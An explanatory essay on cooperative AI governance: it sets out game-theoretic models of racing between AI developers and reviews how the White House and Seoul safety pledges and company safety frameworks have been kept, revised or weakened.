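# Institutions for cooperative AI governance: how pledges, standards bodies, shared testing and treaties are meant to hold developers and governments to common rules

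## Why rival developers and governments need institutions to keep shared rules

Cooperative AI governance is the attempt to hold the companies that build advanced AI, and the governments that regulate or sponsor them, to common rules while they continue to compete. The most important companies are frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train AI models at or near the most capable level of the time. The rules cover, for example, how thoroughly a company tests a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, and what it does if it finds some. No government has authority over every developer, and no higher authority binds governments, so much of the field consists of efforts to keep parties to rules they could abandon.

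A shared norm is a rule of conduct, such as "test before release", that several developers or governments say they accept, whether or not it is law. A standard is a written specification precise enough for someone to check whether a developer has met it. A standard for testing before release would name the tests and the passing results. A pre-commitment is a promise about what one will do if a stated condition arises. A conditional commitment takes effect only if others make or keep the same promise. Verification is how one party establishes that another is keeping an agreement, and enforcement is penalizing a party that breaks a rule. Any of these can exist without the others. For example, companies can sign up to a norm that has no written standard, and an inspector can verify a breach that nobody has the power to punish.

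Developers can need institutions to keep a shared rule even when they all want it. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause in AI development if he knew every competitor would pause too. He said he thought he would. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why coordination should be hard when each firm would like it to happen. A small game-theoretic model explains much of the difficulty.

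### A game in which racing always pays

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between taking care (spending time and computing power on tests and safeguards) and racing (spending them on speed). Neither sees the other's choice before making its own. Each number measures how good an outcome is for one developer, all things considered.

| | B takes care | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
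| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B takes care, A gets 3 by taking care and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by taking care and 1 by racing. So A gets 1 more by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both took care. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

This can happen even if neither developer is reckless or misinformed. More trust doesn't help, because A would still gain 1 by racing even if it were certain that B would take care. A joint announcement that both will take care doesn't help either, because it leaves the numbers in the table unchanged.

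*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave an early mathematical version of this worry, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works instead of causing a disaster. All the teams share one level of "enmity", which measures how much each minds a rival's success, from 0 (indifference) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster). Suppose capability varies over the same range as safety and no team knows any team's capability, including its own. At equilibrium, where no team gains by changing its own choice, two teams at full enmity each choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams at full enmity, it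 is 80 percent. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces the chance of disaster to zero.

These figures come from a deliberately simple model and are not forecasts, but newer work supports the direction of the effect. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can stand in for human thinking at most tasks. In the model, splitting the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed and raises existential risk. Beyond a critical number of firms, all of them race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value.

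In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) applied the argument to real companies. They asked why drug makers, who also profit from being early, don't race to the bottom on safety, and concluded that regulation, liability and customers have raised the minimum standard. They thought these pressures were weaker in AI, because neither buyers nor regulators can easily judge how safe a system is, and much of the harm would fall on people who never bought anything. They added that companies can cooperate on safety and still compete on everything else.

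In their general version of the game, five things make cooperation more likely. Four are changes to the payoffs in the table: a higher reward for joint care (3), a higher payoff to a lone careful developer (0), a lower payoff to a lone racer (4), and a lower payoff from joint racing (1). The fifth is greater trust, meaning that each developer assigns a higher probability to the other taking care.

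### Adding detection and a penalty

Now let someone catch a racer with probability p and impose a penalty L. Racing against a careful rival brings an expected 4 − pL. Taking care brings 3, so care is better when

3 > 4 − pL, which means pL > 1.

If the rival races, a developer gets 0 for taking care and 1 − pL for racing, so care is again the better choice when pL exceeds 1. Above that threshold, taking care is each developer's best choice whatever the other does. If the chance of detection is one in four, L must exceed 4, the amount the lone racer originally stood to get.

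Deterrence depends on the chance of detection multiplied by the size of the penalty. An inspector who catches every breach but can impose a penalty of only 0.5 deters no more than a fine of 10 with a 5 percent chance of detection. In both cases the expected penalty is 0.5, which won't change the behavior of anyone who gains more than that by breaking the rules. Shared rules therefore need both verification and enforcement, because doing one well doesn't make up for neglecting the other.

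Askell and colleagues compare self-regulation programs in two older US industries. Responsible Care covers the chemicals industry, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects nuclear plants. Observers generally consider the nuclear program more successful. Askell and colleagues suggest one possible reason, which is that a federal agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, backs the program by agreement and can monitor it and impose serious penalties for failures. The two industries differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

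### When the only penalty is the end of cooperation

Often no authority can collect the penalty L. This is normal between governments and common between companies in different countries. The parties can still punish each other by refusing to cooperate, provided they deal with each other again.

Suppose A and B play the original game over and over. Each values a payoff in the next round at d times the same payoff now, where d, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Both start out careful, and if either discovers that the other has raced, both race forever after. (Game theorists call this a grim trigger.) Suppose also that a breach goes unnoticed for k rounds. Permanent care is worth 3/(1 − d). A cheat gets 4 in each of the k hidden rounds and 1 in every round after that, which is worth

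[4(1 − d^k) + d^k]/(1 − d) = (4 − 3d^k)/(1 − d).

Care holds as long as 3 is at least 4 − 3d^k, and that simplifies to d^k ≥ 1/3.

When d = 0.8, permanent care is worth 15. Cheating that stays hidden for four rounds is worth about 13.9, so the parties keep taking care, but if it stays hidden for five rounds it is worth about 15.1, and they stop. One more round of secrecy is enough to break an agreement that both sides would like to keep. More patient parties can tolerate longer secrecy, with a limit of ten rounds at d = 0.9 compared with one at d = 0.5.

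*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a closely related result in a much richer model. Two firms continually choose how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of that research, both firms face a risk of disaster. Each firm's newest models stay hidden inside the company for a fixed time before release. When the risk is low, no agreement to keep pace with safety research lasts, however short this delay is. When the risk is high, such an agreement can last however long the delay is. At intermediate risk, it lasts only if the delay is below a certain limit, because a firm that cheats in secret builds a lead its rival cannot undo.

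The discount factor reflects patience, but it also falls if a developer thinks there may not be a next round. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report about rival governments, includes this effect by letting AGI arrive in any round and end the game. Cooperation is easier to sustain when arrival in any given round is unlikely. The threat of losing future cooperation is therefore weakest when the parties believe AGI is close, which is presumably when care matters most.

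### When each would take care if the other did

Suppose the lone racer in the single round gets 2 instead of 4, perhaps because racing creates a risk of disaster that would hit the racer too, and the other payoffs stay the same. Racing is then no longer always best. A now takes care if B does, since 3 is better than 2, but still races if B races, since 1 is better than 0.

A's best choice now depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks B will take care with probability q, care is worth 3q to A and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Care is therefore at least as good as racing when q is at least one half. This is an assurance problem, better known as a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Joint care is stable once both expect it, but unfortunately joint racing is too.

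Boris Babic and Brian Wong, in Fortune (2026), argue that global AI competition resembles a stag hunt more than a race, and Katzke and Futerman (2024) call a contest between states to build superintelligence a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In the RAND model, racing raises a country's chance of being first but exposes everyone to a shared cost. If the expected gain from racing against a careful rival exceeds that cost, the game is a prisoner's dilemma; if the cost is larger, mutual caution becomes stable. According to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, a 10 percent chance of catastrophe is enough to turn the dilemma into a stag hunt if losing everything is nine times as bad as winning is good.

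The two problems call for different institutions. In the assurance problem, each party needs good reason to believe the others. A public pledge, an exchange of test results or a conditional commitment can provide that reason, and once the parties are confident in one another, nobody has to be forced. The same pledge does nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, because a party that believes it still gains by cheating. That problem requires someone who can detect a breach and penalize it. Even a weak penalty helps in the assurance problem, though. An expected penalty of 0.5 still leaves cheating the better choice in the prisoner's dilemma, but it lowers the confidence required in the assurance problem from one half to one quarter.

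Political scientists have long made a similar distinction for treaties between states. *Coordination and collaboration*, an article on international regimes, argues that coordination is self-enforcing and can rest on conventions, while collaboration needs more formal arrangements. Martin (1992) adds in *Interests, power, and multilateralism* that multilateral norms and organizations may be feasible and efficient solutions to coordination problems but not to collaboration problems.

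Nobody knows for certain whether the parties are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, because that depends on how dangerous each thinks racing is, and frontier developers disagree about the danger. A developer that sees a stag hunt may be facing one that sees a prisoner's dilemma, in which case its payoff for being careful is 0. Askell and colleagues point out that any change of incentives that solves the prisoner's dilemma also solves the stag hunt, but the reverse is not true. That seems to me a reason to design for the prisoner's dilemma where the stakes are high, and to be wary of any scheme that works only if everyone already fears racing.

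Transparency alone can make a race more dangerous. In the 2013 model, with two teams at full enmity, letting the teams learn one another's capabilities raises the chance of disaster from one half to two thirds, because a leader who can see a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh find that when firms have middling trust in each other, learning sooner that a rival has stopped can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first, though fast enough detection removes the temptation. An institution needs to reveal whether a developer is keeping the rule, but not necessarily how far ahead that developer is.

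### Is it a race at all?

All of this assumes that being first is a large advantage, and Askell and colleagues concede that it may not be. Companies that enter a market late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies find that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. Abraham and colleagues likewise list a second-mover advantage among the factors that would change their results. In the game, suppose the lone racer gets 2 and the lone careful developer, who catches up by imitation, also gets 2. Each developer then does best by being careful, whatever the other does, so no institution is needed to keep them careful.

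I think this objection narrows the argument but doesn't defeat it. Developers act on the payoffs they expect, so a company convinced that second place is worthless will cut corners even if it is wrong. Askell and colleagues also apply their analysis to a race with no finishing line, as long as being ahead has at least moderate value. But the objection does mean that talk of an unavoidable race can itself do damage, by persuading each side that the other has already decided to race.

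### Four questions for any arrangement

The arithmetic suggests four questions about any pledge, standards body, inspection scheme or treaty: who sets the rule, who can check whether the parties keep it, what a party loses by breaking it, and how the rule changes.

In the game, everyone knows what "care" means. Real developers can test a little or a lot, and Askell and colleagues note that a vague agreement may leave no clear line between keeping it and breaking it. Whoever writes the standard decides where that line falls. If each company sets its own standard, one may mistake another's care for racing and could retaliate over the misunderstanding.

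Who can see a breach determines both p, the chance of detection, and k, the number of rounds before anyone notices. A developer's own staff, an outside evaluator and a foreign government will see very different things at very different speeds. The penalty for a breach is either L or the loss of future cooperation, and it deters a party only if that party expects to bear it. Fines, lost contracts and embarrassing news stories can all be penalties, but they vary greatly in size.

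A shared rule that nobody can update will stop working, because AI moves quickly and the prize for racing alone can grow after the parties have agreed. If the lone racer's payoff in the original game rises from 4 to 6, p times L must exceed 3 instead of 1, and at d = 0.8 cooperation in the repeated game can survive only two rounds of hidden cheating instead of four. But if each party can rewrite the rule alone, a developer about to break it can amend it first, which makes L zero.

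## The White House and Seoul pledges of 2023 and 2024

The simplest of these arrangements is a promise that several companies make together in public. In July 2023, seven US companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. In May 2024, sixteen companies from around the world signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit that the UK and South Korea hosted in Seoul. Neither pledge provided for inspections or fines, so any pressure on the companies to comply had to come from publicity.

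### What the companies promised

The first White House signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024, bringing the total to 16.

In the pledge set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies agreed to red-team their models (deliberately attack them to find dangerous behavior) with help from outside experts. They also agreed to share information about risks with each other and with governments, and to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run). They promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, help users recognize AI-generated audio and images, and publish reports on what their models can and can't do. They also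 promised to study AI's risks to society and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

The promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market in July 2023, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulation covered the same issues, and the White House called them a first step toward binding rules. On the day of the signing, Fortune (2023) noted that some of the commitments called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them to account.

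Nine of the White House signatories also signed at Seoul: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven Seoul signatories were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Elon Musk's xAI, and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai. MLex (2025) reported in February that Nvidia, Magic and two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, had joined, bringing the total to 20.

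The Seoul text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), repeats the eight White House promises almost item by item and adds a more demanding one. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, and describe the steps the company would take if a model reached one. Companies also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not bring the risk back below the threshold. The Seoul pledge therefore commits companies in advance to specific action if a model becomes too risky, while most of the White House pledge is a list of good practices.

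Each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate". It must disclose how it carries out the commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. In those cases, it should share the details with trusted parties such as its home government. It must also explain how outsiders help to check its conduct, "if at all". There is no penalty for a breach. A company may also change its approach if it publishes its reasons, so it could amend a rule shortly before it would have broken it and would only have to explain the change publicly.

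Governments planned to fill some of the gaps. At Seoul, 27 countries and the EU set a goal of developing shared risk thresholds before the summit in France, according to the law firm Freshfields. China was not among them. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, welcomed the companies' pledge but told Tech Monitor that regulation would have to accompany it. When Computer Weekly asked the responsible UK department when it would push for mandatory commitments, it replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

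### Why a promise without a penalty might still work

Once a company has made a public promise, it can no longer answer criticism of a rushed release by saying that it never agreed to the critic's standard. Journalists can compare the release with the text of the promise, employees can quote it to their managers, customers can ask about it before they buy, and legislators can cite it as a reason for regulation. In the terms of the game, these groups supply both the chance of detection and the penalty for breaking the promise.

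Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025 without a detailed account of its safety tests. About two weeks later, Fortune (2025) reported that this appeared to violate the company's promises, citing both the White House and Seoul pledges. Google's spokesperson did not answer the magazine's questions about whether government institutes had tested the model. The details took more than a month to appear. In August, 60 UK lawmakers signed an open letter from the campaign group PauseAI that accused the company of violating its commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google DeepMind told TIME that it was fulfilling them.

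Detection was fast, but the penalty was small and Google could dispute that it had done anything wrong. Under the White House pledge, companies publish a report for every significant new model within its scope, but neither the pledge nor the Seoul clause on openness sets a deadline. Google could reasonably read the text as allowing a delay, though a critic could just as reasonably expect the report on the day of release.

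A pledge with a deadline avoids that kind of argument. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and set a May 10 deadline to finish it. It missed the deadline, as the watchdog group The Midas Project pointed out (Çelebi, 2025, *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*). Anyone could confirm the breach by checking the date, but the only visible consequence for xAI was some bad press.

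### Scoring the White House pledge

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check on the White House pledge. It breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using wording from the pledge itself. For example, it splits the red-teaming commitment into three indicators: whether a company red-teams internally, whether it uses outsiders, and whether the work covers all the risks in the pledge.

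Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator. They agreed on 75.6 percent of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company got one point if that material showed it had done what the indicator required, and zero if it didn't or if the researchers found nothing.

The average score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 percent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80 percent, Google with 76.7 percent and Microsoft with 73.3 percent. Apple came last with 13.3 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. Average scores varied even more across the eight commitments than across the companies.

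| White House commitment | Average score, 16 companies |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Using AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outside reports of flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 23% (17% in the paper's abstract) |

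The two figures for model weights differ because the paper's detailed results give Palantir 100 percent on this commitment, while the abstract counts it among 11 companies with zero. Protecting weights is the lowest-scoring commitment under either figure.

The high score for marking AI-generated content is misleading. Half of the companies made no audio or image models, and the researchers gave most of these companies full scores because they had no such content to mark. Without the four indicators for that commitment, the overall average falls to about 47 percent.

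Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, averaged 74.4 percent, compared with 40.7 percent for everyone else. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 percent and the September group 44.6 percent. Most of the same companies are in both high-scoring groups, and they train the most powerful models, so they have more to report. The difference therefore shouldn't be credited to the association or to signing early. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing business practices fit the commitments better.

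Across the pledge as a whole, companies seem to have been most reliable where the promise matched their commercial interest. All 16 reported what their models can do, which also advertises their products. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, and no company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology. The scores can't show how much of this the companies would have done without the pledge, so Wang and colleagues want future signatories to report what they changed as a result of signing.

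Some of the promises are also too vague to score reliably. Companies agreed to work on "protecting children", for instance, and Meta got that point for partnering with two child-protection organizations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents child sexual exploitation from being detected. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even when a company's other conduct worked against the promise.

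The researchers were stricter about companies' own claims of success. Meta claimed to have met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, but they gave credit only for sharing beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who find security flaws, but got no point because it didn't specify that the program covered its AI systems.

### Who published a Seoul framework

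The Seoul pledge is easier to check, because each company promised a specific document by a specific date. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a public list of the frameworks. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories. So at most 12 were on time, and xAI's was still a draft. By December 2025, METR's list no longer labeled xAI's framework a draft, but no other signatory had joined the 12.

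| Status by December 2025 | Seoul signatories |
|---|---|
| Framework published by March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI |
| Draft in February 2025, finished later | xAI |
| Related document only | IBM (a summary of existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) |
| Nothing published | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

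The Midas Project (2025) graded the original 16 signatories nine days after the deadline and found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge. Meta was among the ten even though it had published a framework. Six companies got an F, and Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-. The group found the risk thresholds vague even at companies that had published their frameworks on time.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a later and more exact review, found that nine of the 12 frameworks contained thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine contained conditions for halting a release, and eight contained conditions for halting development. Those three elements are the core of what the companies promised at Seoul, but ten months after the deadline only six of the 20 signatories had frameworks with all three: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft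 and OpenAI. The thresholds still differed from company to company, despite the governments' plan to develop shared ones.

The Seoul pledge could have been most useful between Chinese and American developers, who signed the same text and have reason to wonder whether the other side is being careful. Yet none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework by December 2025. According to a Carnegie article that METR cites, Chinese companies have made similar promises at home, but those promises give foreign competitors even less to check.

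More recent evidence covers only some of the signatories. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which an expert panel grades nine leading companies, includes seven that signed at Seoul. Five of the seven had published safety frameworks, but Mistral and Z.ai still had not by June 2026, 16 months after the deadline. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed, had no frameworks either. For their safety frameworks, the panel gave Z.ai and Alibaba a D- and Mistral and DeepSeek an F. Because the index grades safety practices rather than honesty, the two companies that broke the pledge did no worse in these grades than the two that never made it.

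### When a company publishes nothing

A weakness of all these scores is that they treat nondisclosure as failure. Apart from public reporting, the White House signatories never promised to publish proof. A company that guarded its model weights very well but kept the details secret to avoid helping thieves would score zero, the same as one that left them unprotected. An average of 53 percent therefore doesn't mean that companies broke 47 percent of their promises.

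A simple count of published frameworks leaves out some of Z.ai's safety work. The company has no published framework, but it answered the Future of Life Institute survey and received credit in the index for some meaningful preparation for incidents and some precautions for AI it uses internally.

Wang and colleagues accept that full openness about security could weaken it. But they point out that at least one company had published enough to meet each of the indicators on model weights, so others could probably disclose more without harm. More basically, a shared promise is partly meant to convince rivals that they can be careful without falling behind, and it can't do that if nobody can see whether it is being kept.

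A hypothetical example shows how the objection and the reply can both be right. In the assurance game of the previous section, a developer does best by taking care only if it sees at least a 50 percent chance that its rival will too. Suppose its initial estimate is 40 percent, and that careful companies publish convincing evidence of their care 25 percent of the time, while careless ones do so 5 percent of the time. If the rival publishes, the developer's estimate rises to 77 percent, and it does best by taking care. If the rival publishes nothing, the estimate falls only to 34 percent, because silence is weak evidence of carelessness, but the developer still races because the estimate remains below 50 percent.

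Precautions that a company keeps secret have some value, since well-protected weights are harder to steal whether or not a competitor knows about the protection, but they don't help solve the coordination problem. As a compromise, the Seoul text has companies give sensitive details to their home governments. That could work between two American companies that trust the same officials. It helps much less between an American and a Chinese company, because neither has much reason to rely on the other's government.

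### After the change of US administration

The Biden administration had said it would keep reminding companies of their responsibilities, but it left office in January 2025. The Trump administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid the companies' commitments, which had never depended on the order.

In early March 2025 Anthropic removed the White House commitments from its website, apparently without notice. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported that The Midas Project had noticed the change, and that Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, then said the company still intended to honor the commitments. A month later, critics of Google's missing report still cited the White House pledge as a standard. A new White House accord followed in September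 2026.

The Seoul pledge is better established in companies' public statements than the White House pledge. In June 2026, Anthropic still had a page that matched its safety practices to the Seoul commitments and to a code of conduct from the G7, a group of rich democracies. Because the Seoul text repeats the White House list, the nine companies that signed in both 2023 and 2024, along with Nvidia, remain publicly committed to those eight practices whatever happens to the earlier pledge.

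Companies have a weaker record on the most demanding part of the Seoul pledge. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approach a danger threshold, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The Seoul text makes no exception for competitors' behavior, but it lets companies revise their approach if they publicly explain why, so a company can argue that it is still keeping the pledge.

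Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as the voluntary system starting to erode before governments had built a lasting replacement. It also noted that the Future of Life Institute has long pushed for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its panelists share serious concerns about advanced AI. Mistral objected that the index penalizes companies that release their model weights openly, since their customers can add their own safety controls.

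The frameworks have remained in use even though the pledge that produced many of them was weakly enforced. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) observe in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that new legislation increasingly uses these frameworks to hold companies accountable. California's Senate Bill 53, for instance, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework.

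## Company safety frameworks as promises to stop

The safety frameworks that companies promised at Seoul follow a design that Anthropic introduced in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months later, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In each document, the company names abilities that would make a model dangerous and promises what it will do if one of its models has them. People in the field call these if-then commitments. In the early versions, the last resort was to hold back a model or stop training more powerful ones until the right safeguards were ready.

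The design appeals to people who disagree about the danger. A developer that expects no trouble for ten years can make the same promise as one that expects it next spring, because neither has to slow down until tests show a problem. Whether a developer does slow down therefore depends heavily on who reads the test results and whether the promise is still in force when they arrive.

### How an if-then commitment works

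A developer starts with a specific route to disaster, such as a model that helps an amateur build a biological weapon. It then sets a threshold, the level of ability at which its existing safeguards would no longer be enough, and specifies the stronger safeguards it would need. Staff test each new model against the threshold. If the model falls clearly short, the company can release it as usual. Otherwise, the company must wait until the stronger safeguards are in place. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, describes Anthropic's older policy this way, as a set of capability levels with matching safeguards and a commitment to pause.

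Because a model can improve between tests, the warning threshold has to be set below the dangerous level. Anthropic originally planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. It meant to set the threshold a factor of six below the dangerous level, so that a model just under the threshold at one test could grow fourfold before the next and still be below the dangerous level.

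The arithmetic behind the sixfold buffer is sound, but nobody could measure the buffer. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and that its methods could not predict one with confidence. Anthropic dropped the number from the new version of the policy.

### A threshold in practice: Claude Opus 4

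In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter "AI Safety Level 3" (ASL-3) safeguards for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had to judge whether the model met the threshold, which was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

One of the tests was a controlled trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards. Anthropic reported average scores of 25 percent for the first group and 63 percent for the second in the model's system card, the report on testing that accompanies a release.

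This didn't prove that the model had crossed the threshold. The trial was small, and writing a good plan doesn't show that someone could build a weapon. But under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force, a model could be released with ordinary safeguards only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the threshold. Anthropic had ruled out the threshold for every earlier model. It decided that it could no longer do so, and that this doubt was enough to require stronger safeguards. It also did a follow-up assessment to check that the model didn't need safeguards stricter than ASL-3.

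To prevent misuse, Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI models that scan conversations and block dangerous ones. To prevent theft of the model's weights, it introduced more than a hundred security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems. Since the safeguards were ready in time, the case tested Anthropic's promise to upgrade its protections but not its promise to stop.

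Eight days before the announcement, Anthropic amended its security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who sets out to steal the weights. Anthropic said the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, not from theft by a few employees. That may be right, but Anthropic still changed the rule just before it first applied, which complicates an otherwise good example of a company keeping its word.

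Anthropic also admitted in its August 2026 risk report that the classifiers had not covered a large body of contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* drew attention to the admission. The public learned of the gap because Anthropic disclosed it. An outsider comparing the policy with the May 2025 announcement would have concluded that the company was doing everything it had promised.

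### What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic wrote in its 2023 policy that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outran its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the full sentence. From the start, the promise had an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state racing recklessly toward catastrophe, in which the company could imagine loosening its restrictions considerably.

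Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024. It kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but added in a footnote that it might lower the requirement if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protections, because its own contribution to the danger would then be small. It said that if it lowered the requirement, it would publicly acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

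On February 24, 2026, Anthropic removed the general promise. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever happens from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are demanding, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

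Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has reached the threshold for automating AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make such an argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

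| Version | What Anthropic promised about stopping |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Pause training if safeguards fall behind, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Don't train or deploy without adequate safeguards, but possibly lower the requirement if a rival passes a threshold without them |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Delay only with a significant lead, or to match competitors that all have strong safety measures |
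| 3.1 (April 2026) | As in 3.0, with a clearer statement that Anthropic remains free to pause in other cases |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | As in 3.1, with a narrower threshold for automated AI research |

On December 2, 2026, when Anthropic last updated its policy page, version 3.4 was still the current one.

Anthropic's conditional promise to delay suits the assurance problem described earlier, in which each party is willing to be careful if the others are. But its conditions are hard to meet. Suppose four competitors are near the frontier, and Anthropic has an independent 80 percent chance of finding strong evidence of good safety measures at each. The chance of finding it at all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. A single careless or secretive competitor is enough to cancel the commitment, and the temptation to cut corners is greatest when there is such a competitor. Anthropic describes the commitments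 as limited and accepts that it will often lack the information to know whether they apply.

### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

In its first Preparedness Framework, OpenAI graded models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk. It promised to release only models that scored medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and to continue developing only those that scored high or lower. In April 2025 it reduced the grades to two. OpenAI now checks whether a model has reached High or Critical capability, according to *AI and Biological Risk*, an article on forecasting dangerous capabilities. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI promised to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified those safeguards.

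The same revision added a clause under which OpenAI might adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk landscape had changed. It would also have to announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

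Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 percent of attempts at serious misuse, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop only 40 percent. Most determined criminals will go to the rival. OpenAI could argue that lowering its own figure to 60 percent would add little danger and still leave its safeguards stronger than the rival's. A third company whose framework allows similar adjustments could then do the same. Each adjustment might look harmless to the company making it, but the least careful developer would have lowered the standard for all three. The argument assumes that criminals know which model has the weakest safeguards, and some won't.

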